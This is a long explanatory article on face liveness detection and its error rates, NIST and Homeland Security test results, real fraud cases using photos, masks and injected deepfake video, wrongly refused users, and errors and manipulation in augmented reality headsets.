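A face recognition system infers that a live person is present by checking images, and sometimes data from other sensors, for signs that a photo, screen or mask would lack, such as depth, the way skin reflects light, or correctly timed movement. The best systems now catch nearly all printed photos, but many phones on sale still unlock for one. These checks are not enough to stop false video fed into the system in place of the camera's images, because the video can show a real, living face. To stop it, the system also needs evidence that the images came from a genuine camera moments ago.

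### From the camera to the decision

During a face login, the camera captures one or more images, and a liveness check scores how likely they are to show a live person. The software then turns the face into a template, a list of numbers that summarises its features, and scores how closely it matches the template stored when the owner signed up. The system accepts the login only if both scores pass their thresholds. Some systems compare the templates before checking liveness.

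Each check can make two kinds of error, which gives four rates.

| Rate | What it measures |
|---|---|
| False match rate | Share of comparisons between different people that the software accepts |
| False non-match rate | Share of comparisons between images of the same person that the software rejects |
| Attack acceptance rate (APCER) | Share of fakes that the liveness check passes as live |
| Real-user refusal rate (BPCER) | Share of real people whom the liveness check rejects as fake |

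The abbreviations come from the international standard, which calls the last two the attack presentation and bona fide presentation classification error rates.

The false match rate measures how often a system accepts strangers who show the camera their own faces, so a low rate offers little reassurance about thieves. Google added separate measures for deliberate attacks in Android 8.1 (Android Developers Blog, 2018). One is the spoof accept rate, which measures how often a system accepts a known-good copy, such as a picture of the owner's face. An impostor without a fake can also do better than a random stranger. In a US government trial described in Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T’s RIVTD biometrics assessment*, impostors of the same demographic group as their target were ten times more successful.

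If the two checks fail independently, their errors combine as follows:

chance of refusing a real user = 1 − (1 − BPCER) × (1 − false non-match rate)

chance of accepting a fake = APCER × chance that the fake matches the owner

With a BPCER of 3% and a false non-match rate of 1%, the system refuses about 4% of genuine attempts. A clear photo of the owner nearly always matches, so the liveness check is almost the only barrier against it. Someone who uses makeup to resemble another person matches less reliably, but their face really is alive. *Detection of Makeup Presentation Attacks based on Deep Face Representations* (2020) therefore reports both how often an attack matches its target and how often the detector misses it.

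The standard defines APCER separately for each type of fake, because an average can hide a weakness. Suppose a laboratory tries 900 photos and 100 masks, and the system accepts 1% of the photos and 60% of the masks. Overall, it has accepted 69 of 1,000 fakes, or 6.9%, but an attacker who knows about the weakness can use a mask and succeed 60% of the time.

As with a car's detector, moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Because real users vastly outnumber attackers, even a check that rarely refuses a real user can refuse more real users than fakes. Suppose one login in 1,000 is an attack, and the liveness check refuses 1% of real users and catches 95% of fakes. In a million logins, it stops 950 fakes and refuses 9,990 genuine attempts, so about nine in ten refusals are mistakes. A bank that hears mostly from customers angry at being refused has a strong incentive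 to loosen the threshold.

### Photos, masks and video that never passed through a lens

The cheapest presentation attack uses a printed photo. A screen can show a moving face, which defeats a check that only tests for a blink. A mask also reproduces the depth of the nose and cheeks, but a convincing one takes more skill and money to make. The attacker may want to pass as someone else or to avoid being recognized.

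In an injection attack, software imitates a camera and feeds the login system a file or stream, such as a stolen recording or a face that an AI model generates live. The danger is greatest in remote checks, such as when a bank asks a customer for a selfie, because an attacker can control the phone or computer that sends it. Ngan, Grother and Hom (2023) warn that a virtual camera on a personal device is hard to distinguish from a physical one, in their NIST report *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10*. Injection is less of a threat to a phone's own unlock, since an attacker who picks up a locked phone does not control its software.

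A check for physical signs of life can't reliably catch injected video, because a stolen recording of the account holder has all of them, including real skin, natural blinking and light falling on a solid head. These signs show that the person in the video is alive, but not that she is in front of the camera now. A good generated face can show the same signs. It may also contain traces of the software that made it, but those are unrelated to whether a body is present.

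### Depth, skin, movement and a trusted camera

Depth sensing works well against flat fakes. A nose stands about 2 cm in front of the cheeks, and a sensor accurate to a few millimetres can measure that at arm's length. A photo is flat, and bending it doesn't create the shape of a nose. A mask does have a nose, so a system that has to resist masks needs another cue.

Infrared light can help tell a live face from a fake. Phone screens emit almost no near-infrared light, so a face on a screen looks dark or blank to an infrared camera. In shortwave infrared, which has longer wavelengths, the water in skin absorbs much of the light, while many mask materials reflect it. Researchers have trained detectors on this difference, as in *Deep Models and Shortwave Infrared Information to Detect Face Presentation Attacks* (2020), but ordinary phones don't have shortwave infrared sensors.

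Software can also look for movements that a living body makes involuntarily. *A-Live* (2026) uses the sensors in ordinary phones to measure tiny movements produced by nerves and muscles. On Android phones it accepted 9 of 61,000 fakes (0.015%) and refused 13 of 3,000 real users. On iPhones it accepted none of 40,000 fakes and refused 8 of 2,500 real users. These are the developers' own figures, and they ran the Android attacks on a device farm, a bank of phones used for automated testing. Tens of thousands of trials give a precise error rate for the fakes they used, but are much weaker evidence of how the system would handle a fake designed to imitate the movements.

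In a challenge and response, the system asks the user to do something unpredictable, such as turn their head in a given direction, or flashes colours from the screen and looks for their reflection on the face. This is a defence against old recordings. If the system asks for three turns, each chosen at random from four directions, one recording has the right sequence with a probability of

(1/4)³ = 1/64

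Longer sequences reduce the chance further, but they take more time and are harder for some people to follow. Randomness doesn't help against software that puts the victim's face on the attacker's in real time, because the attacker turns his own head as told.

The most direct defence against injection is proof that the camera and the device are genuine. A protected chip in the phone can digitally sign the images along with a random number that the bank has just sent. The bank's server checks the signature and the number, so a video from a virtual camera or an old signed recording fails. A remote login also needs a liveness check, because a genuine camera pointed at a photo produces a correctly signed picture of that photo. Requiring signatures also shuts out customers whose old phones or laptop webcams can't supply them.

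### How well software alone did in NIST's 2023 test

NIST tested 82 algorithms from 45 developers on about 20,000 images and videos of attacks and 21,000 of real faces. The algorithms received only ordinary colour images, with no data from extra sensors, and could not prompt the person to do anything. NIST kept the images secret so that developers could not train on them. The table shows the best result for each type of fake when the attacker tried to pass as someone else.

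| Type of fake | Fakes missed, if the system refuses 1% of real faces | Real faces refused, if the system misses 1% of fakes |
|---|---|---|
| Photo or screen, edges or hands usually visible | 0% | 0.01% |
| Photo or screen, zoomed in | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| Flexible silicone mask | 0% | 0.03% |
| Undisclosed type 7 | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| Undisclosed type 1 | 7% | 6.9% |
| Undisclosed type 4 | 13% | 20% |

The zoomed images showed the same kind of photos and screens, but with the edges and the attacker's hands out of view. Errors rose for every algorithm, in some cases sharply, which suggests that some had partly learned to spot fakes by the edges and hands.

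The undisclosed types matter more than the top rows, because NIST named only fakes that several developers could already detect. All nine types in the test were publicly known, so developers could have prepared for them. The table also overstates how well any single product performs, because different algorithms produced the best results in different rows. Summing the scores of four of the better algorithms beat the best single one on every type of impersonation. The perfect result on silicone masks comes from 207 images, and even if these were all independent, zero misses would be compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 1.4%.

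Ngan and colleagues found no consistent pattern of higher refusal rates for any race or sex, although they did not design the test to study this. The test did not cover injection attacks, and the algorithms it evaluated are now more than three years old.

### What the Homeland Security trials found

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has since tested commercial products at a facility in Maryland. Some were active systems, which ask the user to do something, and others were passive systems, which only analyse an image. The first trial used 660 people and more than 1,200 attacks. Two of the six active systems and two of the 15 passive ones stopped every attack. The median system missed 2% of photo and screen attacks, but the worst missed 88%.

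The median active system, which asks users to perform actions, accepted 85% of real users, while the median passive system accepted all of them. Active systems refused 9% of people aged 18 to 45 and 20% of those aged 46 and over, so a service that offers only active login would put older customers at a disadvantage.

The 2025 trial covered six active and 12 passive systems. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* reports that eight of the passive systems met the department's limit on refusing real users, but only one met its limit on accepting fakes. Two of the active systems met the limit on refusals, and three met the limit on fakes.

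| System | Type | Fakes accepted | Real users refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paravision | Passive | 1.7% | Under 0.5% |
| Idemia Public Security | Active | 3.3% | 4.8% |
| Identy.io | Active | 0% | 6% |

Identy.io narrowly missed the 5% limit on refusals. Paravision's product chief argued that the results disprove the view that passive checks are weaker. They do for Paravision's own product, but the other 11 passive systems all let through too many fakes. Passive checks are quicker, though. Paravision's took 2.3 seconds to run, while an average login with Idemia's took 23 seconds, although that includes the time the user spent on it.

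We can't tell from the two trials whether the technology has improved, because the products changed and the attacks may have too.

### Dark rooms and unfamiliar phones

Both trials took place in a test facility, but people often log in under worse conditions. In *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios*, Howard, Plesh and colleagues (2026) measured how changing conditions affect real users. They photographed 634 volunteers with an iPhone 14, a Google Pixel 7 and a Samsung Galaxy S22, then ran the images through nine commercial passive systems. The vendors had set their systems to refuse about 1% of real people.

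| Condition | Systems that refused under 3% of real users on all three phones |
|---|---|
| Office light, staff guiding the capture | 7 of 9 |
| Good light, user alone with an automatic app | 4 of 9 |
| Near darkness, staff guiding the capture | 1 of 9 |

Refusals often depended on the combination of software and phone. In near darkness, one system refused 66% of people photographed with the iPhone, 38% with the Pixel and 4% with the Samsung, though it refused nobody on any of the three in office light. But another system did worst on the Samsung when users took their own pictures. Across all the systems, the researchers' statistical model predicts that a product refusing 1.4% of people in office light will refuse 2.8% in the automatic app and 5.4% in near darkness.

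Customers own thousands of phone models with different cameras and image processing, so a product that works on these three phones may fail on others. The light was also warmer and came more from the front in the automatic app than in the staffed sessions, which may account for some of the difference in results.

The study included no attacks, so it doesn't show that darkness lets fakes in. Darkness could still do so indirectly. Howard and colleagues point out that a company may loosen the threshold if its customers keep failing the check, and the system would then miss more fakes in good light as well.

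Results on public collections of fake faces can hide this weakness, because developers can train on those collections. Software that looks for traces of AI-generated video is likely to have a similar problem, because a new generator may leave different traces from those in the training data, and the attacker can choose which generator to use. A camera signature doesn't depend on recognising the generator, which is a strong reason to prefer it on devices that can supply one.

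### Why a printed photo still unlocks many phones

A printed photo of the owner is the simplest kind of fake, and it fooled face unlock on 133 of the 208 phones (64%) that the British consumer organisation Which? has tested since October 2022. The share was 53% in 2023, 72% in 2024 and 63% in 2025. Each year's tests covered a different set of phones, so the figures reflect what was on sale that year and don't show whether particular phones improved.

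Depth sensing explains the clearest difference between phone brands. Apple's Face ID measures the depth of the face, which is why printed photos generally don't fool iPhones, according to Biometric Update's *Many smartphones don’t detect face biometrics spoofs or properly warn consumers*. Most Android phones rely on flat images from an ordinary camera.

The best algorithms in NIST's test, however, caught nearly every photo using only colour images. Price is also a poor guide to whether a phone will detect a photo. TechCentral.ie's *More and more phones with failing facial recognition* (2026) reports that a photo unlocked Samsung's €1,250 S25 Ultra, while all the Google phones passed. Samsung's newer S26 range passed the tests by Which?, according to STV News' *'Face unlock' feature can be tricked by photos on 60% of phones*. These tests used printed photos, so a phone that passes may still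 accept a screen or a mask.

Android sorts unlocking methods into three classes, using tests of how easily a fake fools them and of how securely the phone handles the data. Class 3 is the strongest, and it allows up to 7% of fakes to succeed. Biometric Update's *Biometrics pros school Google on Android PAD specs* reports critics' view that the limit should be closer to 1%. If each attempt succeeds independently, the chance that at least one of five works is:

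1 − 0.93⁵ ≈ 30% with a limit of 7%

1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 5% with a limit of 1%

The 30% figure is too high for an attacker who has only one fake, because a photo that fails once will probably fail again. A thief also needs the phone and a good likeness of its owner. Still, the critics have the better argument, because the label "strong" suggests more protection than a one-in-14 failure rate provides.

The classes also limit the damage. Google says that contactless payments above £45 require a Class 3 unlock, according to Biometric Update's *Native smartphone face biometrics can be spoofed*, so a phone that is easily fooled by a photo should not allow those payments by face. A thief can still open any apps the owner has left logged in. Most of the phones that failed displayed a warning that face unlock is not secure, but an owner who dismissed it during set-up may not remember it.

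Which?'s *Face recognition on new phones easily spoofed with a printed photo* compares its results with a voluntary European standard, under which a system that uses flat images should be fooled no more than once in 50,000 attempts. That limit is so low that it probably applies to strangers trying to unlock a phone with their own faces. If so, a phone could meet it and still unlock for every photo of its owner.

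### What the standards require laboratories to test

ISO/IEC 30107-3 is the main standard for testing how well a system resists photos, screens and masks. It defines the APCER and BPCER and how to report them, so that laboratories measure the same thing, but it leaves the pass mark to whoever relies on the test. That is why Google can accept 7% of fakes while its critics want 1%. A vendor's claim to have "passed" the standard therefore means little without the APCER for each type of fake and the BPCER at the same threshold.

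It doesn't cover injected video either. For that, laboratories use a European specification, CEN/TS 18099. It explains how to plan a test of whether a system detects injected data, and requires the laboratory to check that the system still accepts real people, because a system that rejected everything would otherwise score perfectly. According to the Swedish edition, SIS's *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2026), the specification excludes presentation attacks and the evaluation of cryptographic mechanisms such as secure chips, so a system that relies on signatures from such a chip would need a separate security evaluation of the chip.

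The testing lab iBeta began offering tests against the specification in 2026, according to Biometric Update's *iBeta launches Injection Attack Detection testing against CENS/TS 18099* (2026). An international standard based on it, ISO/IEC 25456, is due in 2027. Specialists in biometrics and information security are drafting it together, because injection is partly an attack on the face check and partly an ordinary computer break-in. Biometric Update's *EAB previews biometric injection attack detection standardization developments* reports that experts are discussing a minimum list of attack methods for testers to try. Such a list would make results comparable, but developers might then prepare mainly for the attacks on it.

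*Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Abruzzi and colleagues, 2025), the fourth revision of the US agency NIST's guidelines for proving identity online, covers both kinds of attack. It sets requirements for biometrics and, in a separate part, for preventing injection and detecting forged media. According to iProov (2025), which sells such checks and so is not a neutral source, a service at the middle of three assurance levels must check for presentation attacks and analyse the images for signs of AI generation when someone proves their identity remotely with no staff member present. Assessors can now use more independent criteria from the Kantara Initiative, which certifies identity services. The criteria, published in March 2026, turn the identity-proofing requirements into points an assessor can check, according to Biometric Update's *Kantara updates digital identity certification criteria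 for latest NIST revision*.

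## What happens when a fake face is accepted or a real one refused?

A criminal whose fake face passes a check can act under someone else's name, for example to open a bank account, empty one or issue tax invoices. A genuine user who is refused may lose access to money, benefits or work. Refusals are much more common than successful attacks, but most refused users get in on a second attempt, so refusals mainly harm people whom the software rejects repeatedly.

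### Accounts opened in somebody else's name

Prosecutors in Shanghai charged two people over a tax fraud that began in 2018 and became public in 2021. According to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese government-run facial recognition system hacked by tax fraudsters*, the group bought high-definition photos and personal details on a black market and used an app to turn the photos into videos of faces nodding and blinking. When the government's identity system asked for a live face, the phone sent one of these videos instead of starting the camera. "The system accepted that I was in front of the camera," one suspect said.

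The accepted faces let a shell company issue fake invoices worth 500 million yuan (about $76 million), though the tax lost was presumably smaller. The faces belonged to real people, so the comparison with the official photos worked as intended, but the system did not check that the video came from the phone's camera. Requiring images signed by the camera would have blocked the video. The tax office could also have capped how much a new company could invoice before someone visited it, which would have worked however good the video was.

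In the Netherlands, a 34-year-old man used altered pictures to open 47 accounts at the bank ABN AMRO, according to Security.NL's *Man krijgt celstraf voor oplichten van ABN Amro met behulp van deepfakes*. In some applications he blended his own face with the one on the identity document. A blend resembles both people, so it can score above the match threshold for either. He got some of the documents by advertising a flat in Amsterdam and asking applicants for a copy of their ID. Criminals used the accounts to receive money from people they had tricked by posing as bank staff. In June 2026 a court sentenced him to two and a half years in prison, six months of it suspended, and ordered him to pay the bank just over €13,000.

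ABN AMRO began investigating because one account had a woman's passport and a man's selfie, according to DutchNews.nl's *Man opened 46 bank accounts using deepfakes and stolen IDs* (2026). The account was already open, so the automatic check had accepted a mismatch that a clerk would probably have questioned. Reading the passport's chip would have been a stronger check, because the issuing state digitally signs the photo stored there, and someone who alters the printed photo can't alter the signed one.

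The bank could also have compared the applicants with one another, since the judge noted that the face shape, hairstyle and beard in the pictures matched the defendant's. But at the false match rate NIST used in its mugshot tests, 3 in 100,000, comparing one selfie with 5 million customers would flag about 150 innocent people. Comparing it with only the latest 10,000 applicants would flag 0.3 on average. A stricter threshold could reduce that further, though it might also miss some of the blends.

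In May 2024 the Dutch finance minister told parliament that a widely reported theft by face recognition had not happened in Europe or at a Dutch bank, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid De Vree (PVV) aan de Minister van Financiën* (2024). ABN AMRO began its investigation a year later. Police arrested a second suspect in October 2026, according to Blik op Nieuws' *Man (38) verdacht van oplichting bank blijft langer vastzitten*.

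A fake face that passes one check can give a fraudster an identity that is accepted in many places. Spanish police arrested a man in Murcia whom they accuse of trying 38 times to obtain digital certificates in the names of more than 30 people. The holder of a certificate can sign documents online as the person named on it. Help Net Security's *Split-second deepfake glitch blows digital certificate fraudster’s cover* (2026) describes how the man appeared on video calls with a forged ID card while software changed his face to match it. On one call the software glitched and exposed his real face. The certificate company had also reported a string of suspicious requests. Such reporting is a better defence than waiting for a glitch, because face-changing software keeps improving. Police have not said how many of the attempts succeeded.

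A Brazilian ring used manipulated videos and realistic masks to get into about 3,000 accounts on gov.br, the login for the country's public services, according to Souza Júnior (2025) in *O novo estágio da criminalidade cibernética no Brasil*. Jornal Empresas e Negócios (2025) reports that some of the faces belonged to dead people, and that the ring wanted the benefits linked to their accounts. Checking the death register would have stopped the logins to dead people's accounts without image analysis.

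### Bank thefts in South-East Asia

GoldPickaxe, a malicious phone app found in Thailand and Vietnam, asks victims to record a video of their face and photograph their identity card, and it intercepts their text messages. The security company that discovered it suspected that thieves then used what it collected to log in to victims' bank accounts from their own phones.

The evidence that criminals used the stolen data to enter accounts is mixed. Group-IB's *Gold Rush is back to APAC* states that its researchers had seen no documented case of this. But Thai police confirmed the method, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *GoldPickaxe Trojan Blends Biometrics Theft and Deepfakes to Scam Banks*, which is good reason to believe that it works. A Vietnamese victim also lost about $40,000 in early 2024 in a scam that included a face scan, but according to The Record, Group-IB only suspected a link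 to the GoldPickaxe app.

In such a theft, the bank's software accepts a recording of the right face from a phone not previously linked to the account. A code sent by text message would not help, because the app can read the victim's texts. A second check is useful only if the thief doesn't control it too. A bank could block transfers from a newly added phone for a day and alert the customer in the meantime, though this would annoy people who buy a new phone.

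The same group has since moved on to Indonesia. *GoldFactory / GoldPickaxe*, an advisory from the Bangladeshi government's computer security team (BGD e-GOV CIRT), describes a campaign timed to the tax season that imitated more than 16 trusted brands. One sample of the software listed 118 banking apps as targets.

By 2026, thieves could buy tools to get past a bank's face check. Hanoi police broke up a group that had bought software abroad, adapted it with AI and sold devices that did this. Buyers used them to steal more than 14 billion dong (about $530,000), according to Dân trí's *Nhóm tội phạm dùng AI tạo phần mềm "lách" sinh trắc học* (2026). MIT Technology Review found 22 Telegram channels and groups advertising such tools or stolen biometric data, according to CafeF's *Cảnh báo* (2026). In one demonstration, a money launderer in Cambodia got into a Vietnamese bank account belonging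 to a man of about 30. When the app asked for a live face, he used a still picture of a woman who looked nothing like the owner, and he had access after 90 seconds.

A liveness check should have rejected the still picture, and a comparison with the owner's face should have rejected the woman. The fact that the picture passed both suggests that the bank's software was not actually checking it, perhaps because the tool had tampered with the app or the phone. If so, more accurate face software would not have helped. Vietnam now requires banking apps to shut down on phones that show signs of tampering, and since July 2026 banks must also detect fake faces, according to Biometric Update's *Vietnam nears universal digital ID as biometric fraud controls tighten*. At TPBank, small businesses need both a face check and a one-time code for transfers above 10 million dong, about $380.

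Neither rule stops people who rent out their own faces. Police in Hung Yen province say that an illegal gambling site paid people monthly fees to open bank accounts and scan their faces whenever it wanted to transfer money. The face was live and belonged to the account holder, so the check was correct to accept it. VietnamPlus' *Online gambling ring with over 38.6 million USD in transactions uncovered* reports that the money went through 13 accounts, an average of about $3 million each. A bank can notice sums that large from the payments alone. Vietnam's central bank runs a system that looks for suspect accounts and issues warnings, as Báo Công Thành Phố Hồ Chí Minh's *Bài cuối* (2026) describes.

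### A game character passes an age check

When Britain's Online Safety Act began requiring age checks for adult content in July 2025, reporters used a video game character's face to pass the check on Discord, a chat service. PC Gamer's *Brits can get around Discord's age verification* explains that the check asked users to open and close their mouths, which the character could do because the game lets players change its expression. The trick took about 30 seconds and unlocked adult channels. The movement prompt seemed to block a still picture from a magazine cover.

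An age check has no stored face to compare with the new one, so only the liveness check can stop a fake. The character also passed Reddit's check, made by Persona, but not Bluesky's, made by Yoti, according to The Express Tribune's *Players in UK are bypassing age verification using Death Stranding 2* (2025). So some products could resist the trick even then, though a few informal attempts are weak evidence of how reliably they could do so.

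When an age check accepts a game character's face, nobody loses money, but a child can use the same trick to get in. Requiring an identity document from everyone would be harder to fool but would reduce privacy. Discord's 2026 plan is a compromise. It infers most adults' ages from their account activity, and the rest must scan their face or upload an ID to avoid teenage restrictions, according to EFF's *Discord Voluntarily Pushes Mandatory Age Verification Despite Recent Data Breach* (2026). An adult who won't do either keeps the account but can't, for example, speak in the large audio channels that many communities use for events. The EFF, a digital rights group that opposes mandatory age checks, argues that Discord's 2025 data breach shows the danger of handing over identity documents.

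### Doors, cars and robots

An attacker at a door faces a camera that someone else owns, so injecting video is difficult, and photos, screens and masks matter more. A guard in the lobby would notice a mask, but at an unattended side door the attacker has time to try several fakes.

A door that identifies people by face alone has to compare each face with everyone on its list of permitted people. At the NIST rate, an office with 500 staff would admit about 1.5% of strangers who showed their own faces. If staff also carried cards, the door would compare each face only with the cardholder's, and a thief with a photo of an employee would also need that employee's card.

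Refusing real employees can make the same door less secure. If those 500 people each enter twice a day and the software refuses 1% of attempts, the guard has to let in about ten people a day by hand. A guard who does this every day may stop looking closely, and an intruder can then pretend to be an employee the camera didn't recognise.

Genesis, Hyundai's luxury brand, sells a car that unlocks when it recognises the owner's face and can use a fingerprint to authorise driving. With this setup, someone who fools the camera can steal a bag from the seat but can't drive away. If the car doesn't recognise its owner at night, far from home, she needs a key that works without the camera.

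A home robot that takes orders from people it recognises could obey a stranger holding up a photo of one of them, and unlock the front door or hand over medicine. A recognised face should be enough for harmless requests, such as playing someone's music, but the robot should ask for a code before doing anything the household could not undo. No recognised face should override the robot's safety limits, and it must stop for anyone in its way, whether or not it recognises them.

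### Genuine users who are refused

Suppose a service handles a million logins, of which 100 are attacks. Its software accepts 2% of the attacks and refuses 1% of real users:

attacks accepted = 100 × 2% = 2

real users refused = 999,900 × 1% ≈ 10,000

The service therefore refuses about 5,000 genuine users for every attack that succeeds. If each successful attack cost $40,000, as in the Vietnamese theft, the two attacks would cost $80,000, or $8 for each refused user. A stricter threshold that stopped one of the attacks but doubled the refusals would be worth it only if a refusal cost less than $4. A refusal costs less than that for someone who just tries again, but far more for a courier who can't start work, and the bank or employer that sets the threshold doesn't pay for the lost day.

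The number of people who stay locked out depends on whether refusals are independent. The table compares two groups of a million genuine users, both with an average refusal rate of about 1%. In the first, everyone has a 1% chance of refusal on every attempt. In the second, 99% of people have a 0.5% chance of refusal on each attempt, and the other 1% have a 50% chance.

| Refused on | Same chance for everyone | A hard-to-recognise 1% |
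|---|---|---|
| The first attempt | 10,000 | About 10,000 |
| The first two attempts | 100 | About 2,500 |
| The first three attempts | 1 | About 1,250 |

Real refusals are closer to the second column, because an old phone or a dim flat affects every attempt. In the Homeland Security trials, products that asked users to perform actions refused older people more often. People with facial paralysis may be unable to make the movement, and blind users may struggle to centre their face in a frame they can't see.

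In Britain, Uber Eats removed Pa Edrisa Manjang, a Black courier, from its app in 2021 after its selfie check repeatedly failed to match him. He brought a discrimination claim with support from the Equality and Human Rights Commission, and Uber settled in 2024. Uber maintained that people review such decisions, but no reviewer corrected the error before Manjang lost his income. The settlement doesn't establish how often the software failed to match other Black couriers.

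Many American states had a similar problem during the pandemic, when they used the identity company ID.me to verify applicants for unemployment benefits. Applicants who failed the automatic check had to wait for a video call with staff, and congressional investigators found that waits in some states averaged more than four hours. A service that refuses 10,000 people needs enough staff to help those still locked out after several attempts, who number more than a thousand in the second column of the table.

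Mistaken matches can also harm people without any attacker. A face search can return the people who look most like the culprit even if he isn't in the database. In Detroit, software matched a blurry image from a shop's camera to Robert Williams's old driving licence photo. A security contractor who had only watched the video then picked him out of a set of photos. That was hardly an independent check, because the software had selected him for his resemblance to the man in the video. Police wrongly arrested Williams in January 2020 for stealing watches and held him for about 30 hours. In 2024 the city paid him $300,000 and agreed not to arrest anyone on a face match alone.

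### Why a stolen face cannot be reissued

After a password leak, the customer can replace the old password with an unrelated one. A bank can also replace a stolen face template by computing a new one in a different way and deleting the old. But if a thief has a good photo or video of the customer, the new template will match it too, because it describes the same face. The thief can also try the photo or video at every other service the customer uses.

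Photos of faces are also cheap. In a Chinese case, a man sold photos matched to identity card numbers for 15 to 20 yuan each, about two or three dollars, according to BTW Media's *How criminals used AI face apps to swindle users*. His group turned the photos into moving faces to get into payment accounts.

A phone's own face unlock limits this damage because the template stays on the phone, so a thief with a photo also needs the phone. The thief also needs the phone if a bank accepts a face only from a phone the customer has already registered. If that phone is stolen, the bank can cancel its registration and the customer can replace it. A service that accepts a face from any device can only turn off face login.

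### Who bears the loss

Whether a bank must refund a theft can depend on who approved the payment and who has to prove it. Kifid, the Dutch complaints body for financial services, has decided several such disputes, though the three 2026 cases below did not involve fake faces. In June, Kifid (2026) found for a customer whom a fraudster had persuaded to move money, because her bank could not prove that the payments had gone through the agreed approval steps. In January, Kifid (2026) had rejected a complaint from a customer who personally made the transfer after a fraudster's call. Kifid also stated in *Uitspraak 2026-0775* (2026) that unusual or large payments alone do not show that a bank knew about a fraud.

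By that reasoning, if a thief uses a fake face to get into a customer's account, the customer should get the money back, because the customer approved nothing. But the fraud is hard to prove, because the bank's records will show an accepted face and a high match score, just as they would for a genuine login. A bank that relies on face login should therefore have to produce further evidence, such as proof that the login came from the customer's own phone, so that customers don't have to prove they were not in front of a camera.

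When someone uses a fake face to open an account, the person named on it may not be the bank's customer. Kifid's *Uitspraak 2025-0069* (2025) concerns a man who said that someone else had opened accounts at several banks in his name. One of them received a fraud victim's money, and the bank gave the victim the man's name and address. Kifid ruled that the bank was allowed to do this. The ruling helps people who have lost money to trace where it went, but if the man was telling the truth, the bank gave out the details of another victim.

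People who scan their own faces to help criminals are in a weaker position. After the gambling case, Vietnamese police warned that anyone who rents out an account or authenticates for someone else may be legally liable.

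## What can go wrong when a headset or glasses misread the scene?

An augmented reality device that misreads its surroundings can draw a marking in the wrong place, cover a hazard with a virtual object, or tell a blind wearer that a road is clear when it isn't. These errors do harm only if the wearer acts on them, because the device doesn't steer or brake. In experiments, wearers often act on them, sometimes when they know that what they see is virtual.

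Nearly all the evidence comes from laboratories. *Exploring User Reactions and Mental Models Towards Perceptual Manipulation Attacks* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2023) cites research linking injuries and even deaths to apps such as Pokémon Go, a phone game that places virtual creatures in real streets. Distraction can explain such accidents even if the app read the street correctly. There appears to be no documented case of a headset injuring someone by misreading a scene. But few people wear headsets in traffic yet, and investigators would probably record a fall over a hidden step as an ordinary fall.

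### How a device places a virtual object

The device first has to work out where it is. Its cameras pick out distinctive points, such as the corners of a picture frame, while motion sensors measure how it turns and accelerates. The device combines the points and the motion data into a map of the room. Slocum, Zhang and colleagues (2023) explain in *That Doesn't Go There* that each point on such a map has an estimated position and a description of what surrounds it in the image, so that the device can recognise it again. A virtual object has coordinates on the map, and the device draws it where it should appear from the wearer's current position. Some devices also label real objects, such as a door or a tool.

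Each step can go wrong. A blank wall or a dark room offers few distinctive points, so the device's estimate of its own position drifts, and everything it draws drifts too. The map goes out of date when someone moves a table. A wrong label can attach the right instructions to the wrong object. How far a drawing lands from its proper place depends on the distance:

displacement = distance × tan(error in the viewing angle)

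A one-degree error moves a marking by 9 millimetres at half a metre and by 17 centimetres at 10 metres. Delay also displaces markings. In glasses that let the wearer see the room directly, a marking that lags by 0.05 seconds is 5 degrees off while she turns her head at 100 degrees a second. A headset that shows her a video of the room can delay the video to match the marking, but then she also sees real hazards late.

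In spinal surgery, an error of nine millimetres that would hardly matter in a game could put a screw outside the bone. Commercial systems already overlay a patient's anatomy on the surgeon's view during these operations. *Real-Time Visual Obstruction Detection in Surgical Augmented Reality* (Yang, Xiu and colleagues, 2026) reports that tracking errors, misleading depth cues and visual clutter persist in surgical systems.

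### Overlays that cover something important

An overlay can hide a hazard even when it appears exactly where its designer intended. *ViDDAR* (Xiu, Scargill and Gorlatova, 2025) gives the example of a virtual navigation arrow that covers a real stop sign. To prevent this, the device has to know which real objects matter in each setting, since a stop sign matters at a junction but not when it is for sale in a shop.

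ViDDAR uses a vision-language model to name the most important object in the camera image. Other software finds the object's outline, and the system compares the image with and without virtual content to see what the overlay covers. It reports an obstruction if

pixels of the object under the overlay ÷ all pixels of the object ≥ 0.25

It then makes the overlay more transparent. A separate version looks for overlays that mislead without hiding anything important, such as a virtual plant on a smart speaker, which might lead someone to water the speaker. Yang and colleagues, who include two of ViDDAR's three developers, built a faster detector for surgical tools. A small model handles the easy images and passes the difficult ones to a larger model.

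| | Hidden objects | Misleading overlays | Hidden surgical tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test images | 306 | 114 | 350 |
| Accuracy | 92% | 82% | 87% |
| Average delay | 0.53 s | 9.6 s | 0.48 s |

A half-second delay is tolerable for someone on foot, but the 0.53 seconds doesn't include the time the model takes to name the important object. The researchers did that step beforehand, and it typically took more than six seconds. If a cyclist appears after the system has listed the important objects, an overlay can hide the cyclist until someone asks for a new list.

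The detector of misleading overlays would also give too many false warnings in daily use. The published rates imply that 44 of the 114 test images were misleading. The system caught 37 of them and wrongly flagged 13 of the other 70. If only one overlay in 1,000 were misleading, then among 10,000 overlays the system would catch about eight of the ten misleading ones and raise about 1,850 false warnings. A wearer would soon ignore the warnings.

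The surgical detector named the tool correctly in 75% of images and judged the obstruction correctly in 87%, so in at least 12% of images it got the obstruction right by luck after misidentifying the tool. In one failure it mistook a scalpel for a thermometer. In another it recognised a syringe, but the outline-finding software could not locate it. Each picture showed a single tool on a surgical drape, with no hands, blood or movement, and no clinician had checked the labels. Yang and colleagues call the work a pilot study, and the detector's accuracy in an operating theatre would probably be lower.

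### When somebody changes what the wearer sees

A malicious app can mislead the wearer even if the device maps the room perfectly. The app needs an accurate map to put a false object on a real table with the right shadows, so better perception makes the deception more convincing. Attacks on cars and drones, by contrast, work by making the machine's perception worse.

The wearer may be unable to tell an attack from a fault. For *CAESAR*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a simulated search-and-rescue mission for several people in mixed reality, which blends virtual objects into a view of the real world. Their software can add noise to the tracking so that the scene drifts, delay the display, or show a virtual hazard away from the place where it does damage. The first two would look much like ordinary drift and a slow processor. In a user study, delaying the display measurably affected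 how people performed and behaved. The researchers did not test how easily someone could break into a headset.

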